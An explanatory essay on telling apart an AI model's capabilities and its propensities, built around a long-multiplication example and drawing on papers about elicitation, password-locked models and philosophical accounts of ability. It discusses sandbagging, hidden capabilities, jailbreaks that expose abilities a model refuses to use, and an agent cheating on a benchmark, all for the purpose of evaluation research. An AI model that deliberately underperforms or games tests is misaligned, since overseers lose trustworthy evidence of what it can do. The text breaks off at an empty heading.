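# Separating what an AI model can do from what it is disposed to do

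## Two questions about a model: what it can do and what it will do

An AI model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Researchers who test models for safety distinguish the two because a model may not do something harmful even when it is able to, and an ordinary test can give the same result as it would for a model that is unable to.

Multiplication is a harmless way to illustrate the problem. Suppose an evaluator gives three language models the same 500 problems, each asking for the product of two four-digit numbers, and all three score close to zero. The untaught model never learned to multiply numbers that long, so it guesses. The refusing model can multiply, but its developer trained it to turn down arithmetic, so it politely declines every problem. The sandbagging model can also multiply but gives wrong answers anyway. Researchers use "sandbagging"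 to mean performance below a model's real ability that conceals that ability from a test.

The models have the same score but differ in almost every other way. Getting products from the refusing model may only require rewording the request or briefly retraining the model on a few solved problems. Rewording doesn't help the untaught model, which has to be taught to multiply. How to get correct answers from the sandbagging model depends on what triggers its wrong ones.

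Reading the transcripts only partly distinguishes the models. A reader will spot the refusing model at once, but its refusals don't show that it could have multiplied, since a developer can just as easily train a model that can't do arithmetic to refuse. The wrong numbers from the untaught model and the sandbagging model may look exactly alike. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of mathematics benchmarks, that a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors come from large numbers, long chains of steps or something else. The paper is referring to different sources of difficulty, but the same figure can also hide errors caused by unwillingness.

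This happens in real models, though in milder forms. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving answers without the information to support them. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report that ultracrepidarianism made a difference to predictions of success on reading tests where half the questions can't be answered from the passage. A model that always answers will lose points on those questions, however well it reads.

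### How a model comes to multiply, or to refuse

A language model is a very large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, including how to do arithmetic and which topics to refuse, so an inspector can't open a separate file for either.

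The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers train a model. The first, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model goes through billions or trillions of examples, and a language model mostly practises predicting the next piece of a text. Being able to multiply helps it predict what follows "37 × 46 =" and many similar problems. Models acquire abilities in roughly this way, without developers specifically aiming for them. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Given one multiplication problem, it may supply the product or continue with a second problem, as a worksheet would.

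Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the replies they want. In preference training, people judge the model's outputs, or a second model (a reward model) predicts their judgements, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred outputs more likely. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

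Refusals, in which a model declines a request, come largely from fine-tuning. If the examples and ratings favour "I can't help with that" for certain requests, the model learns to give that reply to those requests and similar ones. *Evaluated Properties*, a section of an AI safety textbook, uses refusal as its everyday example of a propensity. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 usually refused politely when asked for harmful or discriminatory content, but users could still obtain it if they worked hard enough at the wording, a practice known as jailbreaking. A successful jailbreak shows that the model already had the ability to produce the content it was refusing to produce. In the same way, the model that refuses to do long multiplication still has the ability to do it.

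So pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, and preference training mostly shapes when the model uses them. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) offers some direct evidence by comparing base models with the chat versions built on them. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable replies, improved the models' performance on language tasks but made little difference on the measure meant to get closest to underlying linguistic ability.

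That result is about language, though, which is what pretraining teaches best, and the division has since become less exact. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers that are checked and found correct, which suits mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining) and from extra computation at the time of use. A current model may well have learned long multiplication after pretraining. The stage at which a developer changed a model is therefore only a hint about whether the change affected an ability or a habit.

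People mostly use models as part of larger systems. The safety report distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which add a chat interface, web access, and often a filter on inputs or outputs. A filter that deleted every number would reduce the multiplication score to zero without changing the model's weights.

### Testing for the best and testing for the usual

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines model evaluation as the "empirical assessment of a model's properties". The slightly stricter definition in *Evaluated Properties* requires a specific property or risk, a method for gathering evidence about it, and a way to draw a conclusion from that evidence. The 500 multiplication problems supply evidence, but the evaluator still has to decide which property to evaluate, because "can these models multiply?" and "will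 these models multiply when a user asks?" need different tests.

To test capability, the evaluator tries to get the best performance obtainable from the model, which is called elicitation. If the model correctly answers too many multiplication problems for luck to explain, and has not memorised them, then it can multiply. But any number of failures shows only that the methods tried so far didn't work. So the evaluator varies the wording, puts solved problems into the prompt, lets the model write out its partial products before it answers, and perhaps fine-tunes it on arithmetic.

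A model's measured performance can depend heavily on how it is prompted. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, could significantly improve its performance. Shevlane and colleagues give this as an example of "capability overhang", in which a model has capabilities that the research community has not noticed. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) compares such cases to a student who cannot do a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. An evaluator who allowed only mental arithmetic would wrongly conclude that she could not solve it.

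How hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's abilities depends on why they are testing it. Developers who want to know how useful a model will be can test it with about as much effort as its users will make. For dangerous capabilities, *Evaluated Properties* recommends maximum elicitation, with the aim of finding an upper bound on the risk. But the best score anyone has obtained is strictly a lower bound on the model's ability. It can be treated as an upper bound only if there is some reason to think that nobody will try harder or more cleverly to elicit that ability.

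To measure propensity, the evaluator needs to see typical behaviour, which heavy coaxing would distort. She words the problems as users would, in many different settings, and records how often the model responds in each way. She might find that the refusing model declines nearly every plain request but fewer of those that mention homework. This result is a pattern of rates rather than a ceiling or a floor, and it can change with the setting even when the model's weights stay the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as behaviours that a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as those it tends to display in real deployment, with real prompts and the safety mechanisms in place. Voudouris and colleagues instead distinguish the two by what makes the behaviour vary, which is the difficulty of the task for a capability and the incentives in the situation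 for a propensity.

In practice, tests of what a model can do also partly measure what it will do, and vice versa. Truthfulness tests are a standard example. A model must both know the truth and report it to give true answers, so a rising score may mean the model is more honest or only better informed. Capability tests can also pick up dispositions. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cheated in one run instead of solving the task properly. The run revealed a tendency, but as a footnote in *Evaluated Properties* points out, it leaves unknown whether the agent had the capability being tested.

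### How the distinction entered AI safety

Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics in 1965, separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. Millière and Rathkopf apply his distinction to language models and warn that performance can mislead about competence in both directions, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it from nerves despite knowing the material. They think researchers have applied the warning almost entirely to good scores and have been too quick to read a model's bad scores as inability. Chomsky's distinction doesn't exactly match the one between capability and propensity. His speakers fall short of their competence through lapses of memory and attention, whereas the refusing model falls short reliably because its developer trained it to refuse.

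In AI safety, the standard reference is a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. It proposes two kinds of evaluation for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how able a model is to cause such harm. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. Alignment evaluations measure how inclined the model is to cause such harm. Signs of this propensity include pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied, resisting shutdown, and giving in to malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities.

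Deception can refer to a capability or a propensity. The 2023 list classifies it as a capability, the skill of constructing a believable falsehood, predicting its effect on the listener and keeping track of what to withhold. *Evaluated Properties* repeats that entry and also lists deception among the propensities, as the tendency to produce misleading output. A model can have the skill but little of the tendency, so a report that a model "scored low on deception" can't be interpreted without knowing which of the two the test measured.

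The paper also uses the two evaluations for different purposes. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Good behaviour is therefore considered only after someone has judged how dangerous the model could be. If the developer of a highly dangerous model wants to deploy it, they need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. For the same reason, the paper recommends evaluations throughout development. Someone who tests only the finished version of a model, as with the refusing model, is likely to learn little about the base model, because the finished version has been fine-tuned for safety.

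Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations. They note that a model may say it has no objection to being shut down, but that this is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

Researchers still make this distinction, though the vocabulary has changed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a section on "dangerous capability and propensity assessment", which states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Romero and colleagues prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded, and they note that the EU's code of practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account. The term also lets researchers describe a model's tendency to refuse arithmetic, for example, without deciding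 whether that tendency is aligned.

Suppose a developer decides that long multiplication is dangerous, takes a model that is good at it, and trains the model until it scores zero. Is the model now like the untaught model, the refusing model or the sandbagging model, and what test would tell them apart? If the developer says the training removed the skill, what must be true of the weights, or of the effort needed to bring the skill back, for that to be accurate? And if the developer argues that the model is safe to release, is it enough to show that the model doesn't multiply, or must the developer show that even a determined user couldn't make it multiply?

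## What it means for a model to have a capability

All of these questions depend on what it takes for a model to be able to multiply, which evaluators often leave unstated. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that a benchmark score does not directly measure capability. Anyone who reads a score that way has already assumed something about what capability is, and the paper's experiments show that reported performance can depend strongly on such assumptions.

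In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to spell the assumption out by adapting a long debate about what it is for a person to be able to do something. This doesn't require models to be agents. People already talk about what non-agents can and can't do, as when they say that an enzyme can't digest a certain protein or that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction.

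In Harding and Sharadin's account, a *query* is an occasion for showing the ability, such as a pair of numbers to add, together with a rule for what counts as success. The *background conditions* are everything else about the test, including how the evaluator words the prompt, how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and whether a filter screens the output. The model is only the function that its weights compute. Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary between model and background conditions is largely a convention, and that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test could equally be counted as part of the model.

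### From one success to reliable success

The crudest possible test of whether a model has an ability is whether it succeeds on one query under one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin show what is wrong with this test by imagining a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word at random. UNIFORM could, by luck, give any answer that a language model has ever given. If "57" is one of 50,000 items in its vocabulary, UNIFORM will begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with the right number about once in 50,000 tries, but nobody would conclude from that reply that it can add.

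Some philosophers think a single success proves a limited kind of ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Most people would put the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm at 0.1%, the same as the chance that she will hit it. Mandelkern concludes that if she tries and hits it, then she was able to, however lucky the throw. But he means the ability to do one particular thing at one particular time. He grants that one bullseye doesn't show she can hit bullseyes in general, which is the kind of ability that claims about models are nearly always about.

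A single failure is equally weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt but is still just as able to sink putts like it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) says a model can also be marked wrong because of random variation in its output, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that misreads the answer. It therefore treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items.

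Saying that a model can do a task requires deciding how reliably it must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of success within a fixed amount of computation. Below the first, which is close to zero, success is effectively impossible, and above the second, the model solves the task reliably. Researchers have to choose where to put the second threshold, and ordinary talk about ability doesn't settle it. For example, Vetter and Jaster (2017) note in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds even though he almost always ran slower than that when he tried.

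The threshold for saying that a model has a harmful capability may need to be very low. Harding and Sharadin say that a single situation in which a model produces something like hate speech may be cause for concern. Another reason for a low threshold is that attackers can try repeatedly. If a model writes working attack code on only one attempt in fifty, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts and can run the code to test it has about a 98% chance of getting at least one piece that works.

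### Competence, and success by coincidence

An evaluator who uses many queries but only one set of conditions can still miss a capability. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may do poorly if someone tests him in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. This is Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance again, and models are far more sensitive to their conditions than Kevin is. A different prompt can raise a model's score, and so can a different way of sampling its output. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers got a significant improvement by changing only how the software split the text into pieces before the model processed it.

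Giving two models the same prompt therefore isn't necessarily a fair comparison, since a prompt that suits one may hold another back. HELM, a large benchmarking project, deliberately used the same prompts for every model. Harding and Sharadin would instead let the evaluator look for the conditions that suit each model best.

The obvious way to allow for all this is to say that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think most machine-learning practitioners work with something like it. It correctly implies that Kevin still has his skill in the badly lit room, because he would succeed in a better-lit one.

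But under the orthodox analysis, a model can get credit for succeeding by coincidence. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies "57". The answer is right, but the model was following an instruction to repeat a number. That prompt alone wouldn't satisfy the orthodox analysis, since it produces the wrong answer to every sum that doesn't come to 57. However, an evaluator could work out each sum herself and put the answer into the instruction. The model would then get every sum right, and nothing in the orthodox analysis rules out those conditions.

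Less artificial coincidences are common. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that three crude rules could largely explain its scores, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse when they tested it on examples where the rules gave wrong answers. Others found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems, so its score on them was weak evidence of whether it could reason about causes.

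### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin address this problem with a conditional analysis. They say a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds at the task, across queries, when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model "tries" when doing the task explains its output better than doing something else would, such as repeating a number or guessing. They use the word without taking a position on whether models have minds.

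They also propose a test for trying, which works by changing the input. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it meets two conditions:

- it changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task;
- it stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't.

When the question is "What is 23 + 34?", a model that is adding should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, and keep it if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 fails the first condition, because it still says 57 when the sum has become 58. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to reply "57", the output fails the second condition, because replacing "+" with "plus" will probably produce a different number. A model that answers 56 to every wording of the question, but gives a different answer when the numbers change,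 is attempting to add and getting it wrong.

The evaluator generates many queries and runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions. She uses a test chosen in advance to check whether the model was trying in each output, and discards those that fail. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

Applied to the three models that scored zero on long multiplication, this procedure improves on the raw score but can leave the evaluator with nothing to score. The refusing model gives the same refusal whatever the numbers are, so its outputs don't count as attempts, and the evaluator discards them instead of marking them wrong. The untaught model may be guessing, and if its guesses change when only the wording does, they aren't attempts either. In both cases, she has to look for other conditions to test under.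 Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that evaluators may then need to examine what happens inside the model.

The sandbagging model can defeat the test altogether by always giving the true product plus ten. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they pass as sincere attempts even though all of them are wrong. The definition works better in this case, because the best explanation of answers that are all exactly ten too high is surely that the model has worked out the products. An evaluator would spot that pattern but might well miss a more irregular one.

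The authors concede that their test has several limits. A test of behaviour can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together might be such a pair. The test also needs both changes that matter to the task and changes that don't, and for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the text matters. It can be hard to say how much an evaluator must reword a question to be sure that the model isn't reciting a memorised answer. And behaviour never fully determines which explanation is best, particularly for systems as opaque as these. The authors offer the test as one way of applying their analysis, and they expect that some cases will require experiments on a model's internal representations.

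Negative results also remain inconclusive, because the model lacks the capability only if *no* set of conditions produces reliable success, and an evaluator tries only a few.

Separating attempts from successes clarifies what a technique does. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas writing out intermediate steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They argue that preference training mostly reduces how often a model attempts harmful tasks and barely changes its chance of success when it does attempt them.

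### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

In the same month, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) gave a definition for use in experiments, which they describe as a brief informal account, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself effectively supply the capability. The capability is *hidden* from someone, such as the developer or an auditor, if such a prompt exists but they don't know the prompt.

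A capability can be hidden from one person but not from another. The researchers built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, which hid the models' capabilities from anyone without the password.

This is close to the orthodox analysis, with the word "reasonable" added to exclude prompts that solve the task for the model, such as the instruction to output 57. The word is less help with memorisation, since a reasonable prompt will also bring out a memorised answer. The phrase "representative of the task" has to exclude that case, so the evaluator needs problems that the model hasn't seen. Harding and Sharadin's test explicitly includes that check.

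*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a capability as present only if performance, averaged over many queries *and* many prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. If a model refuses to multiply under all but one wording in a hundred, its average is about 1%, and by this standard the capability isn't present. Greenblatt and colleagues would say that the model has the capability, because one reasonable prompt is enough. *The Master Key Hypothesis* covers such cases by distinguishing "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from "absent" ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

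### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate what they mean by a "reasonable" prompt with the task of translating single French words into English. A prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could then succeed without knowing any French.

Both examples are clear, but most real prompts fall between them. Ten translated words might only show the model what the user wants, while a thousand would cover a good part of the test. A page of grammar might help a model that half knows the language but be useless to one that doesn't know it at all. Greenblatt and colleagues don't say where the line falls, and there may not be a sharp line.

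Harding and Sharadin's test doesn't settle whether looking words up counts as translating either. A model using the dictionary would change its answer when the French word changed and keep it when the request was reworded, so it would seem to be trying to translate, and succeeding. If the evaluator changed the dictionary to list *chien* as "cat" and the model then answered "cat", that would show it was looking words up. But people translate with dictionaries too, so whether this counts as translating depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

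An evaluator can report a model's success separately for each test condition instead of giving a single verdict. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task under three conditions: with no help, with the prerequisite steps supplied correctly, and with those steps supplied incorrectly. For example, an evaluator could ask for 47 × 36 outright, supply the correct partial products 282 and 1,410, or supply false ones. A model that fails without help but reaches 1,692 from the correct partial products can do the final addition and is going wrong earlier. If false partial products lower its score below what it achieved without help, they are misleading it.

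Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty in a harder form, because it changes the weights. Philosophers discuss a similar case, the "fink". In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. Anyone who touches the wire will find that it conducts electricity, but would be wrong to conclude that it was live before the test. Similarly, if an evaluator fine-tunes a model on thousands of multiplication problems and finds that it can now multiply, the fine-tuning may have created that ability.

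Harding and Sharadin accept that fine-tuning produces a new model, and see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights. They argue that if a model needs very little fine-tuning, compared with its original training, before it can do something, that is indirect evidence that it could already do it. They suggest measuring how difficult a capability is to elicit by the computation required. Eliciting a capability and teaching it then differ by degree, and an evaluator can report where on that scale a result fell.

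Greenblatt and colleagues draw their line at prompts, and say what that leaves out. Their definition covers what someone could exploit through a developer's interface, or what a misaligned model could use. It doesn't cover capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which would be available to anyone who had the weights. They also note that tools and fine-tuning can expand what a model is capable of. The untaught model and the refusing model would come out roughly like this:

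| What the user may do | Can the refusing model multiply? | Can the untaught model multiply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | No | No |
| Use any prompt that doesn't supply the answer | Yes, if some wording gets past the refusal | No |
| Use prompts and give the model a calculator | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it copies the numbers correctly |
| Fine-tune on a few solved problems | Yes | No |
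| Fine-tune on many thousands of solved problems | Yes | Quite possibly |

A capability claim is incomplete until it specifies the access allowed, because "this model can't multiply" is true in some rows of the table and false in others. A reasonable short definition of a capability is what a model can do under some realistic way of using it, whether or not it does so by default. What is realistic depends on the user. Members of the public using a chat window may try a few rewordings, while a well-funded group with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model.

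### A model that never tries

Philosophers found a famous problem with the conditional analysis in its human version, on which a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, and he is "utterly unable to touch one". Under the analysis he is able to take one, but most people would say that he isn't.

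Vetter and Jaster call such cases averted attempts and give a purer example. Betty is in a coma that prevents her from having any mental states but leaves intact all the mechanisms that would take her from one mental state to the next. If she tried to add 279 and 315 in her head, she would get 594. Yet there is a good sense in which a comatose person can't add. Vetter and Jaster conclude that, in one important sense of "ability", a person must have the right mechanism and be able to set it going.

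Harding and Sharadin see that this applies to preference training. They imagine training that works perfectly, so that a model never tries to produce hate speech, however cleverly anyone prompts it. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. In that case, on their analysis, it still has the ability, even though it would be natural to say that the training had removed it. In a footnote they add that they aren't sure this conditional has a definite truth value, given how little they mean by "trying".

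The conditional "whenever it tries, it succeeds" has to describe what would happen if the model did try, which depends on what is still in its weights. If it only summarizes what the model does, it is trivially true of any model that never tries, including one that refuses a task it was never taught. It would then fail to distinguish that model from one that can do the task but refuses.

Mandelkern and others proposed a repair in 2017. They hold that someone is able to do a thing if some action is *practically available* to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. Taking a sweet isn't practically available to Lehrer, so he lacks the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is incomplete, since it doesn't explain what makes an action available to one person and not to another. For language models, Harding and Sharadin can at least quantify availability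 by how likely the model is to produce text that carries out the action, given the input and the background conditions.

With this repair, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability, as intuition suggests, but only relative to the conditions used to estimate those probabilities. If no prompt makes an attempt more than negligibly likely, users who can only prompt the model can't get the behaviour. A short fine-tuning run might still raise that probability enough for people with the weights to get the behaviour.

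Kadri Vihvelin, whose view Vetter and Jaster discuss, distinguishes two ways a coma might work. It might disable the mechanism by which Betty raises her arm, or leave the mechanism intact but stop her from trying to use it. In the second case, Vihvelin thinks, it is correct in some contexts to say that Betty can raise her arm but can't try to, and in others to say simply that she can't raise it. Vetter and Jaster don't think this solves the philosophical problem, but the distinction is useful for models. Training that destroys a model's mechanism for multiplying and training that stops the model from ever starting to multiply could produce identical transcripts, and a developer who says only that the model "can't" multiply leaves it unclear which happened.

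### The glass in the foam

In a second group of cases, something has a disposition but is prevented from showing it. A glass packed in foam won't break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say the foam *masks* the glass's disposition to break. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a content filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks that ability as deployed.

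Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, adds that the glass is a different object from the wrapped package, and only the glass is disposed to break when dropped. Similarly, a company may be right that its chat product can't produce a certain output but wrong to say the same of the model inside. Turyn also argues that a mask can be imperfect. Bubble wrap that cuts the chance of breaking from 100% to 10% still masks the glass's fragility, even on the occasions when the glass breaks. Real filters are also imperfect masks, since they let through some of the outputs they are meant to block.

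Refusal training fits the idea of a mask less well, because it changes the model's weights rather than adding something outside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to the thing it masks. Sungho Choi argues that it can't, because an object isn't disposed to break if something in its own make-up would stop it from breaking. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that anyone who accepts masks, and thinks that typical dispositions are internal to their bearers, should accept internal masks too. Turyn's paper takes no general position but mentions drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with what a person can do, although a drunk gymnast still knows how to do a handstand.

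If internal masks are possible, the refusing model is like the gymnast, in that it can multiply but its training masks this. If Choi is right, the model has become a different kind of object and is no longer disposed to multiply when asked. But Choi also says that the packed glass *is* disposed to break when struck without its packing, so he could presumably say that the refusing model is disposed to multiply when something gets it past the refusal. The two sides disagree about which description is correct, but they would predict the same behavior when a user finds a successful jailbreak.

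The comparison with a glass also has a practical limit. Anyone can see the foam, take it out and strike the glass. A model's refusals and its ability to multiply both come from the same set of weights, and an evaluator may not know how to remove the refusals without affecting the multiplication.

### What a person can do with a model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a user can do it with the model. In their example, a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create it with the model's help. They leave the relation between the two claims for other work, but long multiplication shows how one can be true without the other.

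Suppose the untaught model can multiply single-digit numbers. A user who wants the product of two four-digit numbers can ask it for the sixteen single-digit products, put each one in the right column and add them up herself. The model can't multiply four-digit numbers, but she can do so with its help because she supplies the rest of the skill, including the plan. A user with more expertise can supply more. For example, a programmer who can recognise and fix broken code gets more out of a model that writes code badly than a beginner would.

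Conversely, a model may have a capability that its users can't use, because a filter blocks the output or because nobody has found a prompt that works. Once someone finds one and posts it online, thousands of people can do something they couldn't do the day before, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

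## What a propensity is and how it is measured

A model's propensity to multiply is how likely it is to multiply across the situations and incentives it meets, so how often it multiplies in response to one kind of request describes only a small part of that propensity.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, meaning properties defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. On their account, features of the object and its surroundings must together cause the behaviour. The disposition must also come in degrees, and it must make sense to compare two objects that nobody has tested in the same conditions. An evaluator can measure a disposition without knowing the mechanism behind it, just as she can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing any chemistry.

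A capability varies with the demands of a task, the features that make success harder. For multiplication, these might be the number of digits and carries. A propensity varies instead with incentives, the features that make a model more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour. For a model asked to give forbidden advice, Voudouris and colleagues suggest looking at whether the user offers a moral justification, how urgent or vulnerable she seems, and whether the prompt suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation, none of which makes the advice harder to write.

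They write both kinds of disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given context π and system θ. Here v might be "gives the correct product" or "agrees to multiply", π stands for the features of the situation, and θ stands for whatever about the model affects the result. To measure a disposition, the evaluator keeps the model fixed, changes π in steps, and records how often v happens. For example, a model might get 98% of two-digit products right, 60% of three-digit ones and 3% of four-digit ones, which gives three points on a capability curve. Another model might agree to multiply for 2% of users who give no reason, 20% of those who mention homework and 70% of those who say they are teachers, which gives three points on a propensity curve. In both cases the measurement is the whole curve, or a value taken from it, such as the number of digits at which accuracy drops below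 half.

By this standard, the usual tests don't measure dispositions. Voudouris and colleagues compare averaging benchmark results to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight things into it, including tubes of unknown liquid, chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score isn't a temperature, and a different set of objects would give a different score.

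In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, looking for the worst case rather than the average. This can show that a model will do something harmful in a few situations the testers thought of, but not whether it would do the same in ordinary use.

Voudouris and colleagues point out that regulation such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for assessing both capabilities and propensities. Their proposal is only an outline, with toy examples and no measurements of real models, and they admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of which cues matter. An evaluator who varies the homework, the urgency and the monitoring may therefore still miss a feature that would have changed the model's answer.

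### A curve with two sides

Psychologists have a standard way of drawing such curves for human abilities, called item response theory. Each test question has a difficulty b, each person has an ability θ (here a single number on a scale), and the chance of a right answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases, and the parameter a controls how steeply it rises.

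Voudouris and colleagues object to how AI researchers usually apply this theory, which is to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models failed it. Difficulty then depends on which models are in the study, and adding stronger ones can change the other models' scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes a method that avoids this by rating each question against a written rubric, regardless of how any model does on it. The paper also changes the shape of the curve.

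On the ability curve, more is never worse. But suppose someone has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A very cautious chooser takes the $10, a reckless one goes for the $500, and both get it wrong. The paper therefore assigns each question a band of acceptable propensity, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and multiplies two logistic curves:

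P = A·σ(a(θ − b_l))·σ(a(b_u − θ))

The left-hand σ is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the right-hand σ is small when it has too much. A is a scaling factor that makes success certain in the middle of the band. The formula also uses a steeper slope a for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success fairly close to 50% at each limit. With a band from −2 to +2 and a slope of 1 before steepening, a model at 0 succeeds every time, one at +2 about 54% of the time, and one at +3 about 17% of the time. If b_u is so high that no model could have too much of the propensity, the right-hand σ is always close to 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve.

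The paper uses pots of money to explain why some bands are wider than others. A model that prefers red things has to choose the pot with more money. When the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red can make it choose the wrong pot. When the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference would. If red is on the positive side of the scale, the upper limits for the two choices are 0.5 and 2, and the slope is 1, a model at +1 would choose correctly about 38% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

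A preference for blue does no harm with either pair of pots, so those bands have only one real limit. The band for one of the paper's test questions has two limits, −2 and +2. The question offers a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2, and a strong enough preference for red or for blue leads to the wrong car.

An evaluator needs both limits because the midpoint alone can mislead. Two questions can both have bands centred on zero even though colour is irrelevant to one and the other requires a perfectly neutral model. Replacing the bands with their midpoints worsened predictions of how models would do on unfamiliar tests.

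This approach measures propensities by their effect on success, which works better for risk aversion than for deception. A willingness to deceive might help a model do better at a sales task. To use the curve for safety, an evaluator would have to count the behaviour she wants as success, whether or not the model makes the sale.

### Estimating propensities and predicting results

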